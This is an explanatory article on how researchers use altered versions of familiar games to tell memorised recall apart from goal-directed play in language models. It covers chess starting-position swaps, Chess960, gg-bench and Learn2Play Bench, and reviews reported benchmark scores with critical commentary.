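# Altered versions of familiar games as tests of recall and goal-directed play in language models

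## Why altered games are used to test language models

An altered-game test compares how a language model plays a familiar game, such as chess or tic-tac-toe, with how it plays the same game after a researcher has changed one thing about it. The change can be to the starting position, a rule, the aim, the board or only the wording. The familiar version is the *default game*, and the changed version is the *altered game* or, in some papers, the "counterfactual variant". Researchers make this comparison because a model can find a good move either by recalling familiar play or by working out which move serves the game's aim, and good results in the default game don't show which it did.

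A language model is a program that predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of its making, developers adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text (a "token") in a vast body of writing. That writing includes material about games, so nobody has to set out to teach the model about them. Chess players share their games in a plain-text format, Portable Game Notation (PGN), which lists the moves in order. For example, "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6" records that both sides moved the pawn in front of the king two squares and then brought out a knight. *UniMaia* (2026) puts the public archives of the chess site Lichess for 2013 to 2023 at about 5.2 billion games. *ChessGPT* (2023), which describes a collection of chess text from the internet, lists analyses, discussions and news alongside the games. Advice on other games is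 also common online, such as the tic-tac-toe tip to take the centre square.

Developers rarely disclose which game text a commercial model trained on, but OpenAI has partly done so for GPT-4. According to the company's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the pretraining data included chess games in PGN format, and only those whose players had an Elo rating of at least 1800, the level of a good club player. Pretraining on these games rewards a model for predicting the moves that decent players made, which are often not the best moves. It rewards winning play only to the extent that decent players try to win.

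Models are then trained further on narrower material, and at this stage developers can reward success directly. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) carries out both stages using only chess. It trains first on 54 billion tokens of Lichess games from 2022, then on 156,000 puzzles, which are positions with a known best continuation. Training on puzzles rewards the best move, whereas training on game records rewards the typical one. Even so, training on best moves could produce a model that works them out or one that remembers more of them.

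### Recall and goal-directed play

*Recall* means choosing a move because it, or a similar pattern, was common in the training text. *Goal-directed play* means choosing a move because it leads towards the current goal under the current rules.

Recall and goal-directed play are defined by the cause of a move, and the same move can have either cause. After "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", White's knight attacks the pawn on e5, and Black's reply 2... Nc6 defends it. This reply also follows those moves in a great many game records. A model that plays it may be responding to the threat or continuing a familiar sequence of text. Human experts regularly combine the two. A grandmaster plays the first dozen moves from memory but stops relying on it when told that the rules have changed.

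Recall can go beyond word-for-word lookup. Chess has something like 10^43 possible positions, so most games reach unrecorded positions after a few moves. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) assume that a model has probably seen a position in training if it occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, since books, forums and databases all cover such positions. But they also allow for unrecorded positions that resemble known ones closely enough for familiar patterns of play to work.

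*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a chess-playing transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on starting positions with a shuffled back row. The network showed a habit of this kind, opening by pushing the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares 695 times and choosing other moves about 230 times. Stockfish, a very strong chess program, made those two pushes 267 times and chose other moves about 690 times. Pushing the d-pawn is seldom a bad way to start, so the habit hurt the network's play less than one might expect from these counts. The habit looks like recall because the network's choice varied so little with the arrangement behind the pawns.

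A model can solve many chess puzzles without ever being told the goal of the game. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a small model with 25 million parameters, only on chess positions paired with their best moves. Nothing in its training data explains what checkmate is. Tang tested it on 300 forced-checkmate puzzles, which contain 600 positions to solve, after removing those positions from the training set. The best variant found a correct move in 84.6% of the positions. ChessGPT-Base, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on chess text from the web, scored 27.9% on a single attempt. Another KinGPT variant, trained on 54,681 positions from Stockfish games instead of 13 million puzzles, scored 2.2%.

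Tang attributes the high scores to pattern-matching. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because a network that had to fit 13 million puzzles into 25 million parameters may well have learned something general about mating attacks, and the weak variant differed in both the amount and the kind of training. The result does show that a small network can score high on puzzles. KinGPT reads only positions, so it can't be given a new goal in words, yet it beat models that can read instructions. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research on humans, engines and language models, notes that successful move choice can come from several mechanisms, some without explicit planning. It counts 63 core groups of studies on choosing moves and only 17 on strategic planning.

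### The same model on two versions of a game

A model's move in the default game could come from recall or from goal-directed play, so researchers change the game and keep everything else fixed. They ask the same model the same kind of question about both versions, with the same settings, and score the answers with the same measure. The result is the difference between the two scores. Researchers use one model for both versions because a model that is weak at chess would do badly on almost any version of it, and only its own default score shows how much of the failure was there already.

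If a model scores well on the original game because it recalls familiar moves, it should keep playing those moves after the rules change. Its score should then fall, most of all where the change has turned a familiar good move into a bad one. If the model instead plays towards the goal, it should adapt its moves to the new rules and score about as well as before, as long as the altered game is no harder than the original.

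A model's score may also fall because it pursues the goal it was given but cannot work out the new game. It may lose track of the pieces, for example, or be unable to calculate far enough ahead. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates goal-directedness from ability, defining it as a model's propensity to use the abilities it has for the goal it has received. The paper estimates those abilities on separate subtasks and holds that task performance alone is better evidence of ability than of goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also notes that consistent failure may reflect limited capability. The pattern of errors can help distinguish the two explanations, since a model that relies on recall should make the old game's good moves at the wrong moment, whereas a model that lacks the ability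 should make many kinds of mistakes.

A model might also play an altered game well by recalling that version, because many "new" versions of games already exist online.

### *Reasoning or Reciting?* and its chess task

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this design to become well known, and it covered far more than games. It altered the conditions of eleven tasks while trying to keep the general method of solution and the difficulty the same. Addition in base 10 became addition in other bases, Python was replaced by an invented language that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess began from a different arrangement of pieces.

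In the chess task, knights and bishops swapped starting squares on both sides. This arrangement occurs in real play as one of the starting positions in the variant Chess960. The model received a four-move opening in PGN and had to judge whether it followed the rules. From the usual start, a white knight can go to f3 on the first move. After the swap, the white knights stand on c1 and f1, and neither can reach f3 in one move. The knight on f1 can instead go to e3 or g3, squares no white knight can reach in one move from the usual start.

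A program generated 400 openings for each condition. Of these, 200 were legal from the usual starting position and illegal from the swapped one, and the other 200 were the reverse. A model that always answered "legal" would score 50% in either condition. Because every opening has opposite correct answers in the two versions, a model that knew ordinary chess perfectly and ignored the swap would score 0% on the altered game.

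Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model had understood the new set-up, using what they called a counterfactual comprehension check. For chess, they asked where the four knights and four bishops start, and sampled 15 answers for each of the eight pieces, 120 in all. If a model fails this check, a low score on the main task may only mean that it misread the instructions.

The tests covered four models from early 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. Each model answered once directly and once with the added phrase "Let's think step by step", which prompts it to write out its reasoning. All four are long out of date, so the scores below are historical.

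| Model (2023) | Default, direct | Altered, direct | Default, step by step | Altered, step by step | Check on altered set-up, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 50.0% | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.1% | 54.4% | 60.2% | 48.9% | 93.3% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.2% | 50.0% | 60.2% | 50.4% | 100% |
| PaLM-2 | 48.0% | 51.5% | 48.5% | 51.2% | 23.3% |

GPT-4's results are the most informative. It could name the new squares every time and judged ordinary openings well when it reasoned in writing, but on the swapped board it scored at or near chance. With 400 yes-or-no questions, chance alone moves a score by about five points either way. PaLM-2 was at chance in both conditions and mostly failed the check on the new squares, so it showed no skill that the swap could reduce. GPT-3.5 and Claude showed only a little.

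GPT-4 scored 53.6% on the altered game. If it had judged every opening by the old line-up with its usual accuracy, it would have scored around 12%. So it was neither simply ignoring the new set-up nor applying it reliably. The published accuracy figures don't show whether it mixed up the two set-ups or, for instance, tended to answer "illegal" whenever the board looked odd.

The arithmetic task more clearly supports a role for memory. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 and 38.6% of the time in base 9. It did better in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), and Wu and colleagues link this to those bases being more common in text than 9 and 11. If closeness to base 10 explained the results, the model would have done better in bases 9 and 11. But with sixteen worked examples in the prompt, accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%, compared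 with 99.9% in base 10. That improvement is hard to explain if the model had only memorised sums.

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum". Performance fell consistently and substantially on the altered versions of the eleven tasks, which they attribute to overfitting, meaning that the models were fitted too closely to the default versions. But models still scored above chance on most altered tasks, and those that did better on default versions tended to do better on altered ones. Wu and colleagues also concede that they tried to make the two versions equally difficult but could not always do so.

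The chess task is also limited as a test of goal-directed play because it tested only whether moves were legal. The models never chose a move or faced an opponent, and checkmate did not matter to the task. The result therefore bears on whether a model can follow pieces from an unfamiliar starting position. Testing whether a model plays towards a goal requires the model to choose moves and someone to judge how good they are.

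### How researchers score a chess move

Most chess tests give the model a position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, which packs a whole position into one line of text. The usual start is `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`. The rows run from Black's side of the board to White's, with capitals for White's pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. The rest of the line gives the side to move, castling rights and some counters. The swapped start of Wu and colleagues differs only in the two outer rows, where White's reads `RBNQKNBR`. (They used PGN, but the comparison shows how small the change looks on the page.)

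An *engine* is a program that plays or solves a game far better than the models under test, and researchers use it to evaluate the models' play. Stockfish is the usual choice for chess. It rates positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means a player's advantage is about equal to being one pawn ahead. The engine must play by the rules used in the test, because an engine for ordinary chess can't reliably evaluate a game with different rules.

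*Centipawn loss* is how much worse a move is than the engine's best move. If the engine rates a player's position at +40 before a move and −80 after it, the loss is 120. Pleiss and colleagues roughly classify a loss under 10 as equal to the engine's choice, 10 to 50 as a minor inaccuracy, 50 to 100 as a noticeable mistake, and far above 100 as a blunder. They cap the loss at 1,000 and assign that full amount to an illegal move, the same as for getting checkmated, because under their reading of the rules an illegal move loses the game.

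Centipawns have a known defect. Lichess, in the explanation of its accuracy score, points out that losing 300 of them is a major blunder in an equal position and nearly irrelevant in a game already won or lost. It therefore converts the engine's rating *c* into an estimated chance of winning, with a curve based on real games:

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × *c*))

*Win% loss* is the number of percentage points a move loses on this scale. Dropping from 0 to −300 takes a player from 50% to about 25%, a loss of 25 points. Dropping from +1,000 to +700 takes a player from 97.5% to about 93%, a loss of under 5. Lichess calibrated the curve on games between players rated around 2300, so in a game between two language models the percentages are a convenient scale and shouldn't be treated as forecasts.

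The *random-move baseline* is the score of a player who picks uniformly at random among the legal moves. White has 20 legal moves at the usual start, so this player picks any given one 5% of the time; with four legal moves, it would be 25%. An altered game may offer more or fewer legal moves than the default game, in which case the same raw score means different things in the two games. Pleiss and colleagues therefore divide a model's average loss on its legal moves by the random player's average loss in the same kind of position. If illegal moves were included, a model could score worse than random because the random player never makes an illegal move and so never incurs the 1,000-point penalty. For this reason they also report the *legal-move rate*, the share of answers that are legal moves, regardless of how good those moves are.

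## Choosing what to change in the game

A familiar game can be altered by changing its starting position, board, rules, goal or wording. Each kind of change leaves different parts of the game unchanged, so each can expose a different habit in a model. The examples below come from chess, tic-tac-toe and Nim, in which two players take turns removing stones from piles. In one common version of Nim, whoever takes the last stone loses.

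| Change and example | What stays the same | What recall predicts | What goal-directed play predicts | What else could cause a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting position:** in chess, king and queen swap squares on both sides | Board, moves, goal | Early attacks still aim at the pawn on f7 | Early attacks aim at the pawn on c7 | The model loses track of the pieces; some starts are harder to play |
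| **Board:** tic-tac-toe gets a fourth column, and three in a row still wins | Turns, marks, goal | The model misses lines that end in the fourth column | The first player uses the extra column to force a win | More squares to track; lines are harder to see in text |
| **What a move does:** chess without castling | Board, start, goal | The model clears the squares between king and rook, then tries to castle | The model finds the king another shelter | The model forgets the new rule late in the game |
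| **Goal:** in tic-tac-toe, three in a row loses | Board, start, legal moves | The model completes its own line | The model avoids completing a line | The new goal needs more looking ahead |
| **Description:** Nim becomes a game of dimming light bulbs | Every position, move and outcome | The known winning method disappears along with the word "Nim" | Play is as good as before | Translating the new wording takes extra steps |

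Swapping the king and queen is convenient because it turns ordinary chess into its mirror image. In ordinary chess, only the king defends the pawn on f7 at the start, so beginners often attack it with queen and bishop. After the swap, only the king defends c7, and every attack on f7 in ordinary chess has an equally strong counterpart on c7. The match is exact if neither version allows castling. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies the same idea to language models that evaluate chess positions. It transforms a position by mirroring it left to right, swapping the colours or, if no pawns remain, rotating the board by 180 degrees, then checks whether the model's evaluation changes only as it should.

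Most new starting positions are not guaranteed to be as difficult as the original. Chess960 draws the back row from 960 arrangements, with the bishops on squares of opposite colours and the king between the rooks. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) estimates how hard the decisions are from each arrangement and finds that the difficulty varies. A tester who uses only one arrangement may happen to pick an unusually hard one, so it is safer to sample many.

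Many old moves stay good after a change of goal or board, so the tester learns something only from positions where the old game and the new one call for different moves. In tic-tac-toe where three in a row loses, a player who opens in the centre and then always plays directly opposite the opponent's last move can't lose. No line through the centre can fill with that player's marks, and the player can complete an edge only after the opponent has completed the opposite edge and lost. A model that opens in the centre may have worked this out or may be repeating the usual advice, and the move doesn't show which. On the board with a fourth column, opening on one of the two middle squares wins by force, and the usual advice points there too.

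Changing only the description produces a *disguised game*, which has the same moves and outcomes as the default game but uses other words or symbols. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguises Nim by turning the piles into light bulbs and their sizes into brightness. The game starts with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the second player can always win. To do so, the player writes the sizes in binary (001, 011, 101, 111) and leaves an even number of 1s in every column after each turn, until a move would leave only piles of one stone, when the player should leave an odd number of them. If the first player cuts the 7 down to 4, the only winning reply is to remove the pile of 3, which in the disguised game means switching off the bulb of brightness 3.

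A disguised game can require extra steps even when it is exactly equivalent to the original. In another version of the same game, players add stones until the piles reach fixed targets. The model has to subtract each pile's size from its target to find how many stones are missing before it can use the method.

### One change at a time

If a tester changes two things and the score falls, the result doesn't show which change caused it. The chess variant Horde has this problem because it changes both the starting position and the goal. White starts with 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every white piece.

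In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, the chess-playing network won 31 of 250 Horde games as White and 76 of 250 as Black against weakened engines. Comparing the colours partly separates the effects of changing the army and changing the goal, because White has an unusual army with the usual goal and Black has the usual army with a new goal. The 76 wins as Black are weak evidence that the network adapted to the new goal. Black has a slight advantage in Horde, winning 52% of games on Lichess. The network also reads only the position, so it could not be told that the goal had changed. Capturing pieces is a good habit in ordinary chess, and it serves Black's new goal too.

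To separate the effects of two changes, a tester can compare four versions of the game: the default, each change alone, and both together. The comparison shows whether the effects add up or make each other worse. Some changes can't be separated this way. In Horde chess, for example, White has no king, so Black needs a goal other than checkmate.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) used DeepMind's self-taught game program AlphaZero to examine small changes to the rules of chess, and kept each variant as close to the classical game as possible. Some variants still needed a second change. In ordinary chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. If pawns can move sideways, players could avoid this draw indefinitely by moving them back and forth, so in that variant a sideways move doesn't count as a pawn move under the fifty-move rule. A tester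 should report these extra changes, since a model has to follow them too.

### An engine for the altered game

For tic-tac-toe, a short program can solve the whole game and serve as the engine. It labels every finished board as a win, draw or loss, then works backwards. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a position the opponent loses. To change the goal, the tester changes the labels on the finished boards and runs the program again. Each square is empty or holds one of two marks, so a 3×3 board has at most 3^9, or 19,683, arrangements. The limit is about 43 million for a 4×4 board, which is still manageable, and about 850 billion for a 5×5 board.

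For bigger games, the tester can solve individual positions instead of the whole game. *TTT-Bench* (2025) does this for ordinary tic-tac-toe and three related games, played on two adjacent 3×3 grids, two adjacent cubes and a larger grid. Each question lists the moves so far, and the model must give the next one. A program generates new questions with solutions it can verify.

Stockfish can evaluate play in Chess960, where the goal is still checkmate. It can't play Horde, because Black's goal there isn't checkmate, so the study of the chess-playing network used Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that supports chess variants. If no existing engine supports a rule, a tester can train one, though few testers have the kind of hardware used to train AlphaZero, which learned each rule set by playing against itself. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* compares a day of this training to decades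 of human play.

Pleiss and colleagues treat even Stockfish's ratings as a good heuristic for telling sound moves from unsound ones, without claiming they are the truth. Ratings from engines for rare variants need more caution, because those engines have had far less development.

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, has no opponent, so the tester judges moves with a planner, a program that searches for a solution. The planner also has to use the new rules. In ordinary Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, so a planner treats that push as fatal unless the corner is a marked square. If the tester lets the player pull boxes as well, the same push may be harmless.

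### Is the variant new to the model?

A language model can be very familiar with a game that differs from ordinary chess. Bobby Fischer promoted Chess960 to make understanding matter more than memorised openings, and researchers use it for much the same reason. But people have since written about it at length. The international chess federation, FIDE, added it to the Laws of Chess in 2008 and began sanctioning world championships in 2019. *Machine Learning Algorithms to Predict Chess960 Result and Develop Opening Themes* (2023) trained programs on records of Chess960 games and analysed the themes of its starting positions.

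Horde and atomic chess, in which a capture also destroys the pieces around it, have public rules and strategy guides too. Lichess hosts both and releases its games for anyone to use. The 52% figure for Black in Horde comes from those games.

Success and failure on a documented variant are not equally strong evidence. A model that plays atomic chess well may have adapted to the new rule or recalled advice about atomic chess. If it plays badly, lack of exposure is a less likely explanation than it would be for a newly invented variant, though there is very little text on any variant compared with ordinary chess.

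Obscure rule changes aren't necessarily new. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* notes that some of its variants already had other names. Letting players capture their own pieces is also called "Reform Chess" or "Free Capture Chess", and a 1994 book calls letting pawns move backwards "Wren's Game". The paper itself has been a public source on how to play its variants since 2020.

A simple first check is to name the variant without giving its rules, then ask the model to explain it and advise a player. An accurate answer shows that the model is familiar with the variant. A poor answer is weaker evidence that it is unfamiliar, since a model may follow patterns on the board that it fails to describe.

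Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, suggest making less documented variants by altering the environment, mechanics, objective or number of players of an existing game, or by combining two games. Designing each game by hand gives the most control but takes the most labour. Ying and colleagues mention one group that made 120 variants of grid games such as tic-tac-toe by hand. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) uses a similar set of 121 grid games, most of which nobody had publicly proposed before. It compares models' judgements of how fair and enjoyable each game looks with those of more than 450 people. A tester could have models play the games in such a set, but would still have to supply a solver.

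Drawing the rules at random takes less work. In the chess-like game of *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), each of eight kinds of piece receives a movement rule from a pool, such as "two squares diagonally" or the knight's L-shaped jump. If pieces may share a rule, six rules and eight pieces give 6^8, or about 1.7 million, different games, and no guide covers more than a handful of them. Models in that study had to infer the rules, which adds a separate difficulty, but a tester interested in recall can state them.

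Many random combinations of rules produce a game that is dull, lopsided, or won at once by the first player, and someone has to find and discard these. Also, once a tester publishes a variant with its solutions, later models may train on it, so Ying and colleagues recommend a process that keeps producing new games rather than a fixed set.

### Wholly invented games: gg-bench

Some researchers use new games instead of altering familiar ones. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces gg-bench, a benchmark of two-player games written by OpenAI's model o1. The model wrote 1,000 games, each with a rulebook and a working program, for $1,162. Only 126 passed the filters, so each usable game cost about $9. In one of them, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its value to the player's score, and a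 composite number does the same but also gives points to the opponent.

The filters removed programs that crashed, games that never ended and games without a beatable opponent. For each game, Verma and colleagues trained a program by having it play against itself, and saved copies at four stages of training. They kept the game only if one copy beat another in more than 80% of their matches. The loser of the most lopsided pairing became the language models' opponent. The stronger copies won 91% of their games against these opponents on average, which shows that much better play than the opponents' is possible.

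Each language model played 30 games of every kind. On each turn it received the rules, the current state and a list of the legal moves.

| Model (tested 2025) | Average win rate | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% | run locally |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | $6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% | $101 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% | $118 |
| o3-mini | 31.1% | $258 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5% | $461 |
| o1 | 36.3% | $2,547 |

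The three models with the highest scores are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Newer models have since replaced all seven that were tested. o1 wrote the games, but its margin of error is about six points and overlaps with those of the other two reasoning models, so its score doesn't clearly show that this helped it. The models usually lost because the opponent won, and rarely because they made an invalid move. In one game, o1 traded pieces but never moved another from its starting square, and the opponent moved through the undefended side.

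Verma and colleagues checked how new the games were with software that detects plagiarised code. The typical game's closest match in the set scored 0.41 on a scale where 1 means identical, against 0.72 for known plagiarised programs. This test compares only the code of games within the set, so it can't show whether a game matches an older one from outside. For example, in the game Isolation, players claim squares on a line of 13, never next to a claimed square, and whoever leaves the opponent without a move wins. Mathematicians have long studied this game as Dawson's chess. On 13 squares, the first player wins by taking the middle and then mirroring every move. Results were worse with a weaker model, GPT-4o. Of the 1,000 games it wrote, only 10 survived, and 8 of those were near-copies of tic-tac-toe.

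### Hidden and counterintuitive rules: Learn2Play Bench

gg-bench gives the model the rules. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, hide them. They designed 20 text games by hand, some with rules that contradict common sense. In an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player towards promotion, and hard work doesn't. The model receives a goal and a list of possible actions, and has to find the rules by acting and reading the results. It plays each game five times, or ten times for the five hardest games, and the whole sequence runs three times from a clean start. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is provably the best possible for 14 of the 20 games and a partial or estimated bound for the rest.

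Li and colleagues tested eleven models in 2026 inside OpenCode, a program that lets a model run code and use files while it plays. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average best score, 80.1, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 76.2. GPT-5 Mini came last with 34.0. Students played the same games without code or AI tools, with 21 to 30 people per game. The average student scored 43.6, below ten of the eleven models. Li and colleagues present humans as ahead of agents because the best student in each game, a different person each time, scored 84.3 on average.

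GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0 when run in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding program. This 17-point difference between the two programs is larger than many of the gaps between models, so a comparison of two versions of a game needs to use the same program for both.

The study also has a control for prior knowledge. In a simpler set-up, Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.2 with a full record of its earlier attempts and 36.6 with no record of them. The lower score is about three quarters of the higher one, and it came from prior knowledge and learning within a single attempt, so unfamiliar rules don't make prior knowledge irrelevant.

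Half of the games change their surface between attempts, with new menus or new guests, while the underlying rule stays fixed. Li and colleagues compared these with runs in which nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per attempt when the surface stayed the same and by 2.23 when it changed. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.10 and 3.51, respectively. Some weaker players kept choosing the same menu position after the menu changed, a small-scale form of recall learned during the test itself.

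### What the familiar game provides

Invented games reduce the risk that a model has read the answers, but they also remove the comparison with a familiar version that makes an altered-game test informative. GPT-4o scored 8.9% on gg-bench, but there is no default score to compare this with, and no old best move that the model might repeat. Ying and colleagues want games that prevent a model from reusing what it knows about existing ones, whereas a test for recall needs a game that encourages this reuse but where it leads to bad moves.

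The office game in Learn2Play Bench comes close, since it exploits the expectation that hard work leads to promotion. But when a model fails at it, the cause may be that expectation or the difficulty of finding any hidden rule. A second version of the same length, with an equally hidden rule that hard work does lead to promotion, would distinguish these causes. A model that did well in that version and badly in the original, with the stolen lunch, would be relying on what it already believed about offices.

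## Changing the starting position: the evidence from chess

If a model's skill at chess depends on having seen similar positions, it should play worse as positions become less familiar, even though the rules and goal stay the same. Pleiss and colleagues tested this on general language models, using 1,500 positions in three groups of 500.

For *opening positions*, a program started from the usual setup and followed every continuation that occurs at least 1,000 times in the Lichess database of master games, until it had 500 positions. *Random-move positions* arise when each side makes ten random legal moves from the usual setup. None of them is in the database, but they keep nearly all their pieces and some familiar pawn formations. For *scattered positions*, the program put a king and up to ten other pieces for each side on random squares, and kept only legal positions that aren't in the database.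 The limit of ten comes from a trial with 50 simulated games, in which the positions missing from the database had about 20 pieces on average.

Each model received a position in FEN, without a list of legal moves, and a request for the best move and a reason of at most three sentences. Stockfish scored the moves by centipawn loss, with 1,000 for an illegal move. The GPT models were tested between August and October 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Most models ran at the lowest available *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much reasoning text a model may produce before it answers. GPT-5 ran at both minimal and moderate effort.

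| Model | Legal moves: opening | Legal moves: random-move | Legal moves: scattered | Average loss: opening | Average loss: random-move | Average loss: scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate effort | 100% | 100% | 87.6% | 9 | 70 | 287 |
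| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.8% | 91.8% | 48.4% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 83.0% | 28.0% | 35 | 434 | 830 |

The models wrote each move in two notations. The GPT rows show results for the notation that gives the start and end squares, such as e2e4, and the other two rows show results for standard notation, such as e4. The choice of notation changes some GPT figures by several points, but scattered positions have the lowest legal-move rates and the highest losses in both.

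Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. The random player, which never incurs the penalty for an illegal move, had a lower average loss than the GPT models at their lowest effort in every group, except when compared with GPT-5 on opening positions. Counting only legal moves, GPT-5 at minimal effort lost 26 centipawns per move on opening positions, about a quarter of the random player's loss. On scattered positions, none of the three GPT models at lowest effort beat the random player, even counting only legal moves.

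The models' opening moves often look memorized from opening theory. In the Ruy López, GPT-4o and GPT-5 at moderate effort both gave the most common reply, 3... a6, which loses 13 centipawns by Stockfish's evaluation. GPT-5 at minimal effort chose 3... Nd4, a known but less respected line that loses 43.

Pleiss and colleagues also report that progress slows on positions without familiar patterns. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, average loss fell by 71% on opening positions and 9% on scattered ones. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, it fell by 70% and 6%. Two steps in one company's line of models are weak evidence of a trend, and the GPT-5 figures are for minimal reasoning effort, a setting poorly suited to finding good chess moves.

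### What more reasoning changed

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate cut its average loss by 77% on opening positions, 85% on random-move positions and 65% on scattered ones. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. They note that the loss on scattered positions was about 16 times the loss on opening positions at minimal effort and about 25 times at moderate effort. GPT-5 also used about 3,400 tokens per opening position and 17,000 per scattered position, so each 1,000 tokens cut the loss by an average of 23% on opening positions and 4% on scattered ones.

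Neither figure supports that conclusion very well. The ratio rose because the loss on opening positions fell to about 12 centipawns, and dividing by so small a number makes the ratio large. In absolute terms, the gap between the two groups shrank from roughly 795 centipawns to 287. Harder positions also take more tokens to work out, just as a human player gains less per minute on a hard position than on an easy one. If the reasoning only retrieved familiar moves, it is hard to see why it raised the legal-move rate by 53 points on boards that resemble no recorded game.

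### Check, material and cut-off answers

Pleiss and colleagues show in their appendices that the groups differ in more than familiarity. The side to move is in check in 54% of scattered positions (270 of 500), 3.4% of random-move positions and 0.4% of opening positions. Their program only ensured that the side *not* to move was out of check, as the rules require.

A player in check must move the king, capture the attacker or block the line of attack. Any other move is illegal, however normal it looks. FEN doesn't mark check, so a model has to work out from a line of text that, for example, a distant bishop is attacking its king. Game records put a plus sign after a move that gives check, so a model that learned chess mainly from them may have had little practice spotting check without that sign.

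In one scattered position, White is in check and should move the king away. GPT-3.5 tried to promote a pawn, and GPT-5 at minimal effort tried to capture with a knight on d4. Both moves are illegal because they leave White in check. GPT-5 at moderate effort played a legal move, a knight capture on d6, but it let Black stop White's pawn from promoting and lost 992 centipawns. The random player picked the same move.

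On scattered boards, positions with a check account for 57% to 97% of all illegal moves, depending on the model. The share of illegal answers in these positions ranged from 21.9% for GPT-5 at moderate effort to 99.3% for GPT-3.5. In positions without a check, it ranged from 0.9% to 87.8%.

Pleiss and colleagues point out that every model makes illegal moves more often on scattered boards than on random-move boards, even when positions with a check are excluded. GPT-4o's rate rises from 32.7% to 51.7%, while GPT-5 at moderate effort goes from no illegal moves to about two in 230 positions. Almost all of GPT-5's other rule errors came from mishandling about one check in five.

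Scattered positions also have less material, with about 24 or 25 points per side (counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9) compared with 39 on opening boards, and the two sides are often unequal. With few pawns and exposed kings, one careless move can lose a rook or the game, so the same lapse loses more centipawns than it would in a quiet opening. Dividing by the random player's loss corrects for part of this.

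Results for a strong engine suggest that the type of position itself has a large effect on losses. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that learned by playing against itself, had two seconds per position and never made an illegal move. Its average loss still ranged from 3.9 centipawns in one group to 53.7 in another, presumably the opening and scattered positions respectively. This fourteenfold difference is close to the sixteenfold difference for GPT-5 at minimal effort. Unfamiliarity may again explain some of Leela's difference, since its practice games start from the usual line-up, but a ratio of losses clearly doesn't measure recall alone.

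Claude Opus 4.6's figures are also affected by a limit on answer length. Anthropic's interface requires one, and Pleiss and colleagues set it at 1,024 tokens, ample for a move and three sentences. But Claude began many answers by reasoning in plain text, against the instructions, and 201 of its 1,500 answers hit the limit. Of these, 200 were on scattered positions, and nearly all of the 201 counted as illegal moves. Excluding the cut-off answers lowers Claude's illegal-move rate on scattered positions from 72.0% to 54.3%, close to Gemini's 51.6%. The lower figure isn't reliable either, because Claude may have written longest about the hardest positions. But even if every cut-off answer had ended in a legal move, the rate would be about a third, compared with 2.2% on opening positions.

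### Why illegal moves count for more than weak moves

Pleiss and colleagues treat the illegal moves as stronger evidence than the drop in move quality. Good moves may be harder to find in a strange position, even for humans, so weaker moves could reflect that difficulty. The rules for legal moves are the same in every position, and checking a move against them takes a fixed procedure and no judgement. A player who knows the rules should therefore play more slowly in a strange position but not make more illegal moves.

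This argument does not account for how much the range of legal moves differs between the positions. A check rules out most of the moves that the pieces could otherwise make, so a careless player makes an illegal move far more often when in check than in an opening, where almost any normal-looking move is legal.

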